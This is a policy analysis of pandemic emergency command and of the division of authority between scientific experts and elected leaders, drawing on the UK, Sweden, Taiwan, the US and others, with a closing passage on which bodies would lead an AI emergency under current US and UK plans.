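### Does the system suit health emergencies?

Supporters credit incident command with faster responses, clearer accountability and better coordination between organisations. *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System*, a systematic review, collects many such claims. But these claims are weak evidence that hospitals do better with the system than they would without it.

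*Challenging the Hospital Incident Command Paradigm*, an opinion piece in HSToday, argues that hospital staff did not know their emergency roles, messages arrived late, and two sets of managers made the same decisions. Critics suggest that a rigid hierarchy suits predictable events better than a pandemic. Some emergency managers reply that the original fire service design handled long emergencies better, and that later versions cut too much of its long-range planning.

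Health departments' practice gives the critics some support. All 12 departments in a San Francisco Bay Area study used the system in the 2009 influenza pandemic, but only one kept strictly to it. *The epidemiology and surveillance response to pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* reports that departments far more often used it on and off and returned to everyday reporting lines, which some said was for convenience. The system may not have fitted the work, or people under pressure may just prefer the managers they know.

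In British Columbia, officials interviewed for *How Public Health Organizational Structure Affected the Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* said emergency structures sped up decisions in the first six months, mostly on logistics and operations. But two ministries ran parallel structures, and coordinating them took extra effort. The province reorganised in the autumn of 2020.

In *Perspectives on deployment of humanitarian workers through operational partnerships*, some interviewees from the emergency health response for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh said that its vertical structure sometimes stopped information from moving between teams. Many interviewees also wanted a long-term staffing plan as soon as it was clear that the emergency would last.

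These are mostly interviews with people who worked in the responses. They are good evidence of what went wrong inside an organisation, but none shows whether incident command saved lives. On this evidence, it makes sense to use incident command for supplies, staffing and testing sites in the first months, but not to settle policy or to replace ordinary management for years.

### Adaptations that agencies tried

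**Shorter hours and longer cycles.** FEMA dropped its night shift and let more people work remotely. Hospitals adjusted their command teams to the number of COVID-19 patients, according to interviews in ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Incident Command and Scalability in a Pandemic*. A daily plan makes less sense once the figures change only weekly, because staff spend their time rewriting yesterday's document.

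**Deputies.** The fire service rules already require a deputy to be as qualified as the person they support and ready to take over at any time. CDC's review recommended a backup or co-lead in every key post, along with permanent response leaders and postings of six months to a year. But an agency needs enough trained people to fill these posts. CDC had trained 84 incident managers since 2017, and 98% of them served in the COVID-19 response, leaving almost no fresh managers to take over.

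**A separate policy group.** The Californian designers of incident command also built a second system to divide crews and equipment among several fires. Each commander ran one fire, and a group above them set priorities among the fires. In a pandemic, a similar group of elected leaders and department heads can decide on closures and spending while the commander carries them out. The White House task force and FEMA's joint command roughly followed this pattern, except when the task force bypassed the command. The draft hand-over clause for Washington would forbid such bypassing.

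*The Incident Management Measurement Tool (IMMT)* (Parks, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines a survey of the response team with a visit from an outside assessor, and reports tests in 23 incidents. The tool is meant to help managers change course during an emergency, while the people who noticed a problem are still there.

### Returning to normal management

CDC's graduated scale lets a single programme, one of its centres or the whole agency lead a response. In 2023 CDC moved its COVID-19, mpox and polio responses from the whole agency to individual centres. The scale is better than a choice between a full emergency response and none, and it explains how the polio response can still be open after nearly 15 years.

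A plan should specify what moves a response down such a scale. In June 2020 FEMA handed work back to HHS largely because hurricanes were coming. That was a good reason for FEMA to want its staff back, but little evidence that HHS was ready. A better rule is that every 90 days the commander lists the decisions from the past month that normal managers could not have taken. If the list is nearly empty, the commander hands functions back one at a time, each to a named manager who confirms in writing that the staff are in place.

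The command structure, the money and the legal powers can end on different dates. Calhoun County in Michigan closed its joint command after 32 months, WKZO reported, but its health department continued the remaining work and kept claiming expenses from FEMA. Nationally, according to GAO, the national emergency ended on 10 April 2023, and the public health emergency and the Stafford Act declaration ended on 11 May. CDC's operation closed that August. Managers who think they must keep a command centre open to keep the funding should check whether that is true, because they may be exhausting people for no reason.

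One danger is standing down the command structure too early. *Applying implementation science to infectious disease emergency preparedness and response* divides Stockholm's experience between March 2020 and December 2023 into four phases, and new variants arrived in the third. The stand-down order should therefore name a small team that stays in place and set the level of hospital admissions at which the full structure returns.

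### What to fix for day 1, month 3 and year 2

For the 156-post structure, a plan could set these defaults:

| | Day 1 | Month 3 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours** | Round the clock | 12 hours a day, with someone on call at night | Office hours, with someone on call |
| **Staff, before leave and illness** | 655 | 328 | 37 |
| **Period each plan covers** | 24 hours | One week | One month, plus a plan for the next wave |
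| **Leaders** | A commander and an equally qualified deputy | A second pair, while the first pair rests | A permanent head and deputy |
| **Postings** | 30 days, with a fixed end date | Six months to a year | Permanent jobs |
| **Policy decisions** | The policy group meets daily | Weekly | Through the normal machinery of government |
| **Other work** | Each department lists what it will stop | Managers restart whatever does most harm if left | Departments restore the rest or formally end it |
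| **Way out** | Planning starts on a stand-down plan | First 90-day review and outside assessment | The default is to close unless the commander can justify staying open |

The year 2 figure is the top 31 posts plus a deputy for each of the top six. The other 125 posts return to their departments, whose managers run the remaining work. If a new wave arrives, the month 3 column applies again.

Of the items in the table, longer postings place the greatest burden on the programmes that lend staff, because each loses someone for a year or so at a time. The people who run sexual health clinics have a fair objection to this. The plan should therefore pay for a replacement from the day the posting starts, and hiring has to begin in the first month of the emergency, when people still hope it will be short.

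## Placing scientific experts and elected leaders in the chain of decision

The policy group that decides on closures and spending needs scientists, and a plan has to specify how much of the decision is theirs. Governments arranged this in three ways in 2020. In the UK, experts advised and ministers decided, which left the choice with people voters could remove. Sweden left most of disease control to an expert agency, whose staff knew the subject and were less exposed to short-term media pressure. Taiwan's vice president was an epidemiologist, so one of its top leaders could assess the evidence directly.

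### Experts advise, ministers decide: the UK's SAGE

SAGE, the UK government's emergency science panel, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Officials sent questions, the scientists discussed the evidence, and a secretariat recorded one agreed view in the minutes. Vallance and Whitty then took that view to the prime minister.

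The Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this structure was "sound and effective". Hallett agreed that it needs no fundamental change but found serious weaknesses in how it worked.

One problem was narrow recruitment. Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants, and Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint people who were already known. A modeller from Bristol complained that two London institutions dominated the modelling subgroup. Whitty answered that a panel that included every group would be too large to argue properly, which is true but doesn't explain why so many of the modellers came from the same two institutions.

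The minutes also left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling subgroup, thought this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the practice, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person. His argument supports giving ministers one paper instead of several, but it is a weak reason to leave out a paragraph of dissent below the agreed view.

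Scientists also guessed at what politicians would accept, while ministers were waiting for scientific advice. John Edmunds, another modeller, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. According to the BBC, Vallance also admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

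Ministers were poorly placed to catch such mistakes. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Boris Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" in one meeting and could not grasp doubling times in another. Ministers also confused scenarios, which show what would happen under certain assumptions, with forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and newspapers attacked the modellers when the deaths in those scenarios did not occur.

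The largest gap was that SAGE had no economic counterpart. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there was no estimate of the losses in jobs or output from a lockdown, or of the losses from not locking down. In September 2020 a briefing for Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing the economic effect of letting infections rise. The next month Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

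Lombardelli argued in her defence that nobody could predict how the virus or the public would behave. The epidemiologists faced the same uncertainty but still produced scenarios that people could argue about. Officials had discussed creating an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise.

### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of this phrase at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had already seen its limits on 28 February, after a conversation with Whitty, but he and his colleagues kept using it. He said it was limited because many of the choices were moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle.

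Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no problem with the idea, because scientists gave advice and politicians then made the decision. That describes the procedure fairly, but the public could not check it. The government did not publish the minutes of all SAGE's meetings until 29 May, and did not publish the economic advice at all. Vallance came to think that the phrase had blurred the line between advice and policy. Hallett agrees and suggests it may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received.

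### An expert agency decides: Sweden

Swedish agencies have some autonomy, and ministers traditionally leave them to apply their expertise. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, was the public face of the Public Health Agency, but its director-general was ultimately responsible for its assessments. The government still issued the binding rules, most of which the agency had requested.

Sweden's Corona Commission (2022), which the government appointed to review the response, found that ministers had "too one-sided a dependence" on the Public Health Agency, which led the response until at least November 2020. The strategy the government put on its website on 7 April was vague, and ministers had never formally adopted it. In July the government accepted three scenarios covering a whole year, and it did not ask for regular updates until late November. The agency did not appoint an outside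 advisory group until 17 April, when it had already settled its approach.

The Swedish agency's mandate covered public health in the broadest sense, so its staff weighed infections against other harms before advising ministers. The ministers therefore received advice in which the trade-off had already been made. Politicians normally give central banks, the usual model for independent expert decisions, a narrow aim such as a rate of inflation, but nobody had told the Swedish agency how much illness to accept to preserve a given amount of freedom.

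The agency argued that all aspects of public health should count and that people had to be able to live with the measures for a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation's Initial Response*. The Commission accepted much of this. It called the reliance on voluntary advice "fundamentally correct", supported keeping schools open for younger children, and doubted the value of long or repeated lockdowns. Its main complaint was about timing, as it thought restaurants, shopping centres and similar places should have closed temporarily in mid-March. The limit on gatherings did not fall to 50 people until 29 March.

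The Local reported that Lena Hallengren, the health minister during the first waves, rejected the criticism about relying on the agency. Other ministers had described the Swedish administrative model as an obstacle to stronger leadership. This explanation is hard to accept because the same government could lead when it wanted to. It took charge of the economic response from the start and announced extra spending on 11 March.

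The death figures do not settle the argument. Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) in Europe over 2020 and 2021. But by the end of June 2020 it had recorded more than 5,000 COVID-19 deaths, while Norway, with about half the population, had about 250. The spring figures are a better test of the period when the agency led, but they also reflect long-standing weaknesses in care for older people and infections that travellers brought back from winter holidays. The two-year figures include months when ministers led more actively and vaccines were available. Neither comparison shows what Swedish ministers would have done if they had taken charge in February.

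### An expert in office: Taiwan

Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist, was Taiwan's vice president when the virus arrived. He explained the disease to the public and could discuss the evidence with the president as a colleague. His expertise may not explain Taiwan's early success, because a Taiwanese vice president has few powers of his own and the health minister who commanded the CECC had trained as a dentist. Taiwan also went on having very few cases for another year after Chen left office on 20 May 2020.

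Chen probably did more for the response in an earlier job. He took over the health department in May 2003, in the middle of the SARS outbreak, and ran it until early 2005, the years in which Taiwan built the CECC system. As an expert with a budget and a seat in the cabinet, he could turn the lessons of the outbreak into law while people still remembered it.

Holding office does not protect an expert from a leader who disagrees, though. In April 2020, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed his health minister, the doctor Luiz Henrique Mandetta, after they clashed over social distancing. Mandetta's successor, Nelson Teich, also a doctor, resigned within a month, in May. Although a plan cannot ensure that voters elect an epidemiologist, it can require the lead department to include one on its senior team.

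### An expert agency displaced: the CDC

The CDC gave 17 telephone briefings to journalists in January and February 2020. At the 25 February briefing, Nancy Messonnier, who ran its centre for respiratory diseases, said the question was no longer whether the virus would spread in the United States but when, and that disruption to everyday life "may be severe". The first report of local spread came the next day.

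Messonnier later confirmed to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the warning had angered President Trump. Share prices had fallen sharply, and within hours Alex Azar, the health secretary, held a second briefing to say that the virus was contained. On 26 February Vice President Pence's office began requiring its approval for all media requests about the virus. A list in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) shows no CDC briefings between 9 March and 29 May, while the first wave rose and fell. The Hill reported that the briefings resumed in June.

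Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told Congress on 4 June that Messonnier "has not been sidelined", The Washington Times (2020) reported. He later told the subcommittee that "for a while, none of our briefings were approved". The subcommittee had a Democratic majority and published its findings weeks before the 2022 elections, so its account of the White House's motives deserves some caution. But Trump had appointed Redfield, and career officials described the same refusals.

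The interference went beyond briefings. The White House budget office could in effect veto CDC guidance, and political appointees altered or delayed at least five scientific reports. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second in command, believed that clearer public advice would have saved lives in the early months. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many lives clearer advice would have saved.

In July the CDC also lost its role in collecting hospital data. Its reporting network, which had added a COVID-19 section in March, served nearly 40,000 health facilities, according to *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on US Hospitals and Patients*. On 10 July HHS gave hospitals until 15 July to switch to a system run by a contractor, TeleTracking.

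HHS had a reasonable case for one system. The Spokesman-Review explained that hospitals had been reporting by several routes and that all the data ended up in the department's own database anyway. Redfield said that the CDC supported the change (Jercich, *White House to hospitals*). But hospital staff told NPR (2020) that they had been comfortable with the old system, and the new one suffered delays and inaccuracies. A GAO review the following year found that HHS then kept changing what data it asked for. The transfer was not in itself censorship, but after three months of blocked briefings that spring, people had good reason to suspect that it was. HHS could have answered that suspicion by running both systems side by side for a few weeks.

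The White House wanted the CDC's name on an order of 20 March 2020, though at other times it had wanted the agency to stay silent. The order used the CDC's health powers to close the southern border to many migrants. Martin Cetron, who ran the agency's quarantine division, said the order was "handed to us" and excused himself from working on it, but Redfield signed it. His signature legally attributed a political choice to an expert agency, much as British ministers had attributed theirs to scientists in speeches.

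### Who should have the last word?

The best argument for letting politicians decide is that the hardest choices are not technical. Suppose that closing schools for a month would make a million children miss four weeks of lessons each and prevent between 50 and 500 deaths. Children would then lose between 8,000 and 80,000 weeks of schooling for each death prevented. Better research can narrow that range, but even an exact figure would not settle whether to close the schools. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), puts the general objection to rule by experts as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The Corona Commission made a similar point about Sweden, where "citizens can call their government, but not a government agency, to account".

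The best argument for experts is that politicians have reasons to hide bad news. An alarming announcement hurts leaders at once, while its benefit arrives weeks later and is hard to see. Messonnier's warning is a very clear example. A White House may reasonably want to hear a warning before it reaches the markets and to coordinate what departments say about it, but it doesn't need a veto to do either.

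Giving experts the final say also damages trust in them, because people who dislike a policy start to distrust whoever seems to have chosen it. The evidence for this is only suggestive. *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021) used a 2018 survey of more than 130 countries to compare people who had lived through an epidemic in early adulthood with others in the same country. The first group trusted scientists less but did not think less of science itself. However, the study covers epidemics before COVID-19, and it cannot show whether scientists lost trust because people held them responsible for political decisions.

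International comparisons also cannot show which of the three arrangements works best. *Comparative Covid Response* (2021), by Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues, used case studies of 16 countries and found that plentiful expertise did not guarantee a coherent policy, with the United States as the obvious example. Its coverage ended at the start of 2021, before Taiwan's large outbreak, and case studies cannot separate the role of experts from other differences between countries. A statistical study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that places with more trust in government and between citizens had fewer infections, while preparedness scores predicted little, but it did not record who took the decisions.

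A more useful approach is to divide the work between experts and elected leaders. *The Politics of Crisis Management* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2005) treats making sense of a crisis, deciding what to do and explaining it to the public as separate tasks of leadership. The White House took over making sense of the virus, which the CDC was better at. Swedish ministers left too much of the decision-making to experts. British ministers made the decisions but explained them as though scientists had made them. A plan should therefore give experts control of the assessment and elected leaders control of the choice, with a written record of where one ends and the other begins.

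### Clauses for a plan

1. **Warnings.** The head of the disease agency may publish any assessment of the threat. The head of government's office sees it two hours earlier and may publish a reply, but may not edit or delay it. The agency briefs the public at a fixed time each week, and only the agency can cancel. Nobody moves data collection to a new system until both have run together for 30 days.
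2. **The room.** No major restriction goes to a decision without a disease specialist, an economist, someone who speaks for schools and social care, and an official who would have to carry it out. If a seat is empty, the decision paper says so. Outside experts come from a standing register with open applications, as Hallett recommends, and declare their interests, which would matter even more in an AI emergency because companies hold much of the technical knowledge.
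3. **Dissent.** The minutes give the main view and the group's confidence in it. Anyone who disagrees on a point that could change the decision may add up to 150 words, unnamed if they prefer. The government publishes the minutes within two weeks, with the economic advice beside them.
4. **The signature.** Experts sign the assessment. A minister signs the decision, on one page that lists the options, the expected harms of each, the reason for the choice and a review date. If the law requires an agency head to sign an order, that person attaches a statement on whether the evidence supports it.
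5. **Urgent measures.** The agency may order testing, contact tracing and quarantine on its own authority for seven days. The measures then lapse unless a minister confirms them.

The fourth clause would have required the most from Swedish ministers, who would have had to put their own names to a decision about restaurants in March 2020. It would also have required someone in London to estimate the economic costs of locking down and of not locking down, even if the honest estimate was a very wide range.

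The clause on warnings is the easiest to defeat. No plan can stop an American president from dismissing the CDC's director, but a plan can make it harder to stop briefings quietly. In March 2020 the briefings stopped without any announcement, because officials kept asking for permission and did not get it. With a fixed weekly slot, journalists would have noticed the first missed briefing and asked who had cancelled it.

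## Revising lead roles after the emergency: reforms from 2020 to 2026

Britain and the United States have both changed who would lead in the next pandemic, and the official descriptions of both arrangements are misleading. UK ministers rejected the Hallett Inquiry's recommendation to abolish the lead department model, but then moved much of the lead to the Cabinet Office. The US Congress created a permanent pandemic office in the White House, but within three years it had no staff.

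### What British ministers refused

Hallett recommended that the Cabinet Office replace the lead department. As worded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, this covers preparing for whole-system emergencies, while most of the reforms since then are about responding to them.

Ministers responded to the Covid Inquiry's first report in January 2025. Markson (2025) explains in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that they agreed the Cabinet Office should do more, but only in addition to the lead department. They also put off the recommendation Hallett considered the most important of her ten, an independent statutory body to assess the country's readiness. They argued that the government must remain responsible for policy and resource allocation. This is a weak objection, because the body would only have advised, assessed and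 made recommendations, leaving every decision about money to ministers.

In July 2024 the prime minister set up the single ministerial committee that Hallett had asked for, the National Security Council (Resilience), according to the UK Government's progress update on her first report. She wanted the prime minister or deputy prime minister to chair it, but the job went to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Having such a committee is still an improvement on 2019, when the government disbanded the last one. But a prime minister could settle a disagreement about money between the health department and the Treasury, while this chair has to persuade them.

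### The new plan for running a response

The Amber Book of April 2025 addresses a failure from 2020, when nearly three months passed between Boris Johnson first chairing COBR and the creation of a taskforce that could support him. The handbook's default structure is now the one officials improvised that May: one Cabinet committee for strategy, another for operations, and a taskforce in the Cabinet Office. The cabinet secretary appoints a senior official to be responsible for the taskforce.

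The Cabinet Office has also drafted a "concept of operations" for each catastrophic risk, which describes who does what and how ministers take decisions. The pandemic version includes working plans for the taskforce. In its reply to Hallett's second report, the UK Government (2026) adds that liaison officers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would sit inside the taskforce. In May 2020 such officers might have warned that their governments would reject the slogan "stay alert".

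None of this is in law, and the prime minister of the day will still choose the committees. That seems reasonable, since a prime minister who disliked the default would find a way around it. The hand-over from COBR to the taskforce is a bigger weakness. Hallett asked the government to explain how it would happen. The UK Government replied that after the initial phase "consideration would then be given" to a taskforce, but did not say who would consider it or by when. The progress update on her first report mentions internal plans that set the point at which the Cabinet Office becomes involved. Those plans may be good, but local officials and ministers in Cardiff cannot plan around that point because it is known only within Whitehall.

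A top emergency level is of little use if nobody has to decide whether the country has reached it. The three-level scale in force in 2020 had a catastrophic level above the one at which COBR worked "under the leadership of the lead government department", yet the health department kept the lead until March.

The reply is also thin on three other points:

- Hallett wanted formal cover for a prime minister who cannot work. The government accepted this in one sentence, promising that the prime minister would make "the appropriate arrangements". It did not name a deputy or say how the prime minister would choose one.
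- She wanted the pandemic strategy to provide expressly for the full Cabinet's involvement. The reply describes the two committees and the taskforce but gives the full Cabinet no particular part, so ministers outside the committees could again hear of a lockdown a few hours before the public.
- She wanted governments to publish scientific, economic and social advice routinely. The reply says that SAGE's papers and minutes will come out "as and when appropriate", and makes no similar promise about economic advice.

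### Who prepares before an emergency

DHSC led the work on the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, which it published on 25 March 2026, the same day as the government's reply to Hallett. Under the strategy, which runs to 2030, DHSC will review the evidence on measures such as limits on contact between people, and develop options for ministers that take account of harm outside the health system. This should help with one problem from early March 2020, when modellers had hardly studied lockdowns. The government has also stopped basing its worst-case pandemic on influenza alone, and now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread.

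The health department (DHSC) is still responsible for the pandemic strategy, and the Cabinet Office is responsible for the plan for running the government during a pandemic. They also co-chair some of the boards that oversee catastrophic risks. This is better than the 2019 arrangement, but it doesn't answer Hallett's best argument, because DHSC can still only ask when it needs another department to build something years before an emergency.

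The Cabinet Office is better placed to notice such problems than it was. In 2025 it combined its long-term resilience team with its crisis team to form the COBR Directorate, so that the people who write plans would work with the people who use them. The danger is that crises will take up everyone's time, as preparations for a no-deal exit from the European Union did in 2019, and leave little for reading other departments' pandemic plans. In the year to July 2026 the directorate supported responses to conflict in the Middle East, two terror attacks, three storms, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and record June heat, according to the Cabinet Office's implementation report.

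The Cabinet Office has committed to convene independent panels of technical experts to examine plans for whole-system risks, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. For the first time, a dedicated team also challenged the government's assessment of its 23 emergency response capabilities. The panels come closest to the statutory body that Hallett wanted, but the Cabinet Office runs them, and a later government could end them without Parliament's approval.

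The latest guidance, the *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* of 26 November 2026, covers the Cabinet Office's leadership role in catastrophic whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *The Little Amber Book*, a summary of the crisis handbook, had already described that role for the response phase. More usefully, the new guidance describes what departments other than the lead should do about effects in their own sectors. England had no plan for closing schools in March 2020, and preparing one would now clearly be the education department's job.

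It is unclear whether anyone would find a bad plan. The Cabinet Office describes the document as a basis for "self-assessment and assurance". Self-assessment would have done little in 2019, because the education department would have been judging a plan it had not revised for eight years. Assurance might have caught the problem if the person checking had the time to read the plan and the authority to send it back.

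### Exercise Pegasus

The main test so far is Exercise Pegasus, which the government calls the largest national pandemic exercise in UK history. It had three core days across September and October 2025, with thousands of participants from government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency partnerships. They tested key parts of the taskforce, including the liaison officers. In January 2026, a government whip told the House of Lords that a further phase, on recovery, was due that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

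The government has promised a full report in the winter of 2026, more than a year after the exercise's core days. Hallett had asked for a report within three months of an exercise ending and an action plan within six. Ministers said they would aim to report within three months but might need up to 12 for the largest exercises. If the recovery phase took place on schedule, a winter report would roughly meet that 12-month limit. But DHSC had already used early findings to write its strategy, so for most of 2026 outsiders could not check the published strategy against what had gone wrong in the exercise.

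HHS did better on this point, finishing its report on Crimson Contagion within four months and stating plainly that officials had not known who was in charge. The report didn't help much because the pandemic arrived a few weeks later, but readers can at least see what the exercise found.

Three days of exercises also cannot test what went most wrong in London, because three days is too short to exhaust anyone and a minister in a simulation has no reason to hold on to the lead. Hallett wanted exercises that ran through several waves of infection, held at least every three years. The government has not committed to that interval.

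Real emergencies since 2025 add a little evidence. In May 2026 British officials helped evacuate more than 20 British nationals from the *MV Hondius*, a ship with an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease that usually spreads from rodents. The evacuation needed several departments and foreign governments, but it was closer in scale to the American repatriation flights of early 2020 than to a pandemic. The conflict in the Middle East has been a longer and broader test of the centre of government, but not of the pandemic plan.

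### Has the government done what Hallett asked?

The government has mostly adopted the structure Hallett wanted for the response: COBR at the start, then a strategy group, an operations group and a central taskforce with prepared procedures. All of these now exist at least in draft. If a pandemic began tomorrow, the government would probably have a working taskforce in weeks rather than months. The main doubt is about the first step, because a prime minister who expects the virus to fade without doing much harm can still put off considering a taskforce.

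The reforms have gone about halfway towards abolishing the lead-department model for preparation. The Cabinet Office now monitors departments more than before and reports to a ministerial committee, but it still relies on departments to own the risks and largely judge themselves. Formal abolition matters less than whether the Cabinet Office can make the education department rewrite a plan, and nothing in the published reforms clearly gives it that power.

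Independent scrutiny is the area where ministers have done the least. Panels convened by the Cabinet Office are useful, but they could not publish a finding that embarrassed it.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee reached a harsher conclusion on 16 November 2026. The summary of its report, *Are we ready?*, describes the government as apparently complacent and the country as underprepared. The committee found dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected. It also thought that plans dealt with emergencies one by one, although several might happen together. It wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a chief resilience officer at the highest civil service grade, and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister.

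The committee looked at war, cyber-attacks and food supply as well as pandemics, so its verdict does not show that the pandemic arrangements in particular are bad. Its proposed minister would fix one real problem, that a minister with several jobs will neglect the one that seems least urgent. But a dedicated minister would have no more power over the Treasury than the health secretary has, unless the prime minister visibly backed them. The annual statement may be the better idea, because it needs few resources and would force a prime minister to ask once a year what had happened to the pandemic plan.

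### The United States: an office in law, with nobody in it

In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its high-risk list, which covers the federal activities GAO thinks most need fixing. GAO had made 115 recommendations on the subject since 2007, and 72 were still open. The listing gave HHS no new powers or money, but it brought the problem to Congress's attention. GAO kept it on the list in its February 2025 update.

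In July 2022, HHS raised ASPR from an office on the secretary's staff to an operating division, with the same standing as CDC, and renamed it the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. The change was meant to let ASPR hire people and sign contracts faster, both of which had been weaknesses. But ASPR still could not assign work to other departments, and it did not get the $10 billion contingency fund that HHS had requested after Crimson Contagion. Measured against the capacity check, the reform addressed staff and supply operations but left legal powers and money largely unchanged.

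Congress tried to fix the problem in December 2022 by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. Its director advises the president and coordinates the federal departments, which would have been useful in January and February 2020. President Biden opened the office in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired military doctor.

The office's one serious test was the bird flu that spread through American dairy cattle in 2024. The office could bring the health and agriculture departments together, but the agriculture department decided what to require of farmers. Officials confirmed the first infected herds in March, but the department did not order national milk testing until December. Farmers' reluctance and the limits of federal power over farms caused part of that delay. Still, the case suggests that the office, much like the task force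 Azar had chaired, could coordinate departments but not direct them.

After returning to the presidency in January 2025, Donald Trump left the pandemic office without staff. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned that July. Congress had established the office by statute partly to prevent a new president from dropping it, but a statute cannot make a president fill the posts.

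HHS also announced in March 2025 that it would move ASPR into CDC. A single head could settle disputes like the agencies' earlier clash over who was in charge of returning Americans from Wuhan. But ASPR also responds to hurricanes and buys medicines against chemical attacks, work that fits poorly in a disease agency. The repatriation dispute was still unresolved in January 2026, ten months after the announcement.

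FEMA took over the COVID-19 response from HHS in 2020, but in 2025 it became less certain that the agency could be relied on to do so again. Trump set up a council to review FEMA in January 2025, ordered the federal government in March to shift more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments, and said in June that he wanted to wean the states off the agency. FEMA had at least three acting heads that year, and GAO found that it lost roughly a tenth of its staff in the first six months. States can do more to handle a flood, but in a pandemic they would again be competing with one another for the same supplies.

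If a pandemic started today, the health secretary would probably lead at first, and FEMA would control the disaster money after a Stafford Act declaration. The president would then have to choose someone to coordinate the whole government, as in 2020, and that choice is hard to predict. State plans should list HHS as the first contact and allow for the lead to change within weeks. The position is worse than in January 2020 in one respect, because FEMA was then an experienced organisation that nobody was proposing to wind down.

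### Japan and Australia

Japan handled COVID-19 through a Cabinet office and the health ministry, whose work overlapped. In September 2023 it opened the Cabinet Agency for Infectious Disease Crisis Management, which reports to the prime minister and coordinates the ministries. The agency has 38 staff in normal times and would grow to about 100 at the start of an emergency by drawing on a list of officials from other ministries. Those officials already know they are on the list, an advantage that Northern Ireland's crisis hub could not rely on in March 2020. In April 2025 Japan also merged two research and medical institutes into one body that gives the agency scientific advice. These new arrangements have not yet been tested in a pandemic.

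Australia's new body, the Australian Centre for Disease Control, has a narrower job. It began as an interim part of the health department in January 2024 and became an independent agency in January 2026. The government created it to address a complaint that the states and the national government had worked from different data and advice, and it does not command the response. Command falls under a separate framework, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)*, which the government revised in September 2024. Its top tier is for crises with "extreme to catastrophic impacts", including ones that have disabled parts of government. The Australian National Audit Office then audited whether officials had applied the lessons of 2020 to 2023 in the new framework. Such audits are good practice, but few governments ask for them.

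Australia's division of labour lets its Centre for Disease Control be good at surveillance and advice without also having to run school closures. This avoids the mistake, common after a pandemic, of giving a new disease agency the lead for everything because the last emergency was a disease.

### Telling a working reform from a renamed chart

A government can easily adopt a new name, draw a new diagram and state that roles are now "clear". The following checks are harder to pass, and a reader can do most of them without inside knowledge.

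| What to check | What a working reform has | An example from these reforms |
|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | The new lead can make another department change its plan | The Cabinet Office can set expectations, but departments largely assess themselves |
| **Budget** | Money to spend in the first week without a new law | ASPR rose in rank without getting the fund HHS wanted |
| **Staff** | Named people whose managers have agreed to release them | Japan's agency has a list that more than doubles its size |
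| **Exercises** | A rehearsed hand-over, and a published account of what failed | Pegasus tried parts of the taskforce, with the full report due over a year later |
| **Survival** | The next government keeps the people as well as the law | The US pandemic office kept its statute and lost its staff |

The last check is whether the arrangement survives an election or at least a new leader, so it takes the longest. Britain's lead department model survived the change of party in 2024 and was still in the guidance in November 2026, the year Andy Burnham's government replaced Keir Starmer's. But survival is not always a good sign, because the model also lasted through years when nobody updated the education department's plan.

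Staffing is probably the best of the five to start with. The American office had a firmer legal basis than the British taskforce, which exists only in guidance and draft plans, but it had no staff in 2025. Planners can ask for the rota and call a few people on it to find out whether they know what they have agreed to do.

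## Who would lead in an AI emergency under present plans

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has publicly named a lead agency for an AI emergency, though both have given parts of the work to existing bodies. If criminals used AI to attack a bank, officials in either country would mostly know who was in charge. But they would have no plan to follow if an AI company found that its newest model could do something dangerous before anyone had used it in an attack.

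### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the closest the United States has come to assigning roles in an AI emergency, but it is almost entirely about cybersecurity.

The most surprising job went to the Treasury, which had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and companies look for software flaws, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and cyber defence agency, got the most influential job. Its director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

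These two agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security's civilian cyber defence agency, also had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under this scheme, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

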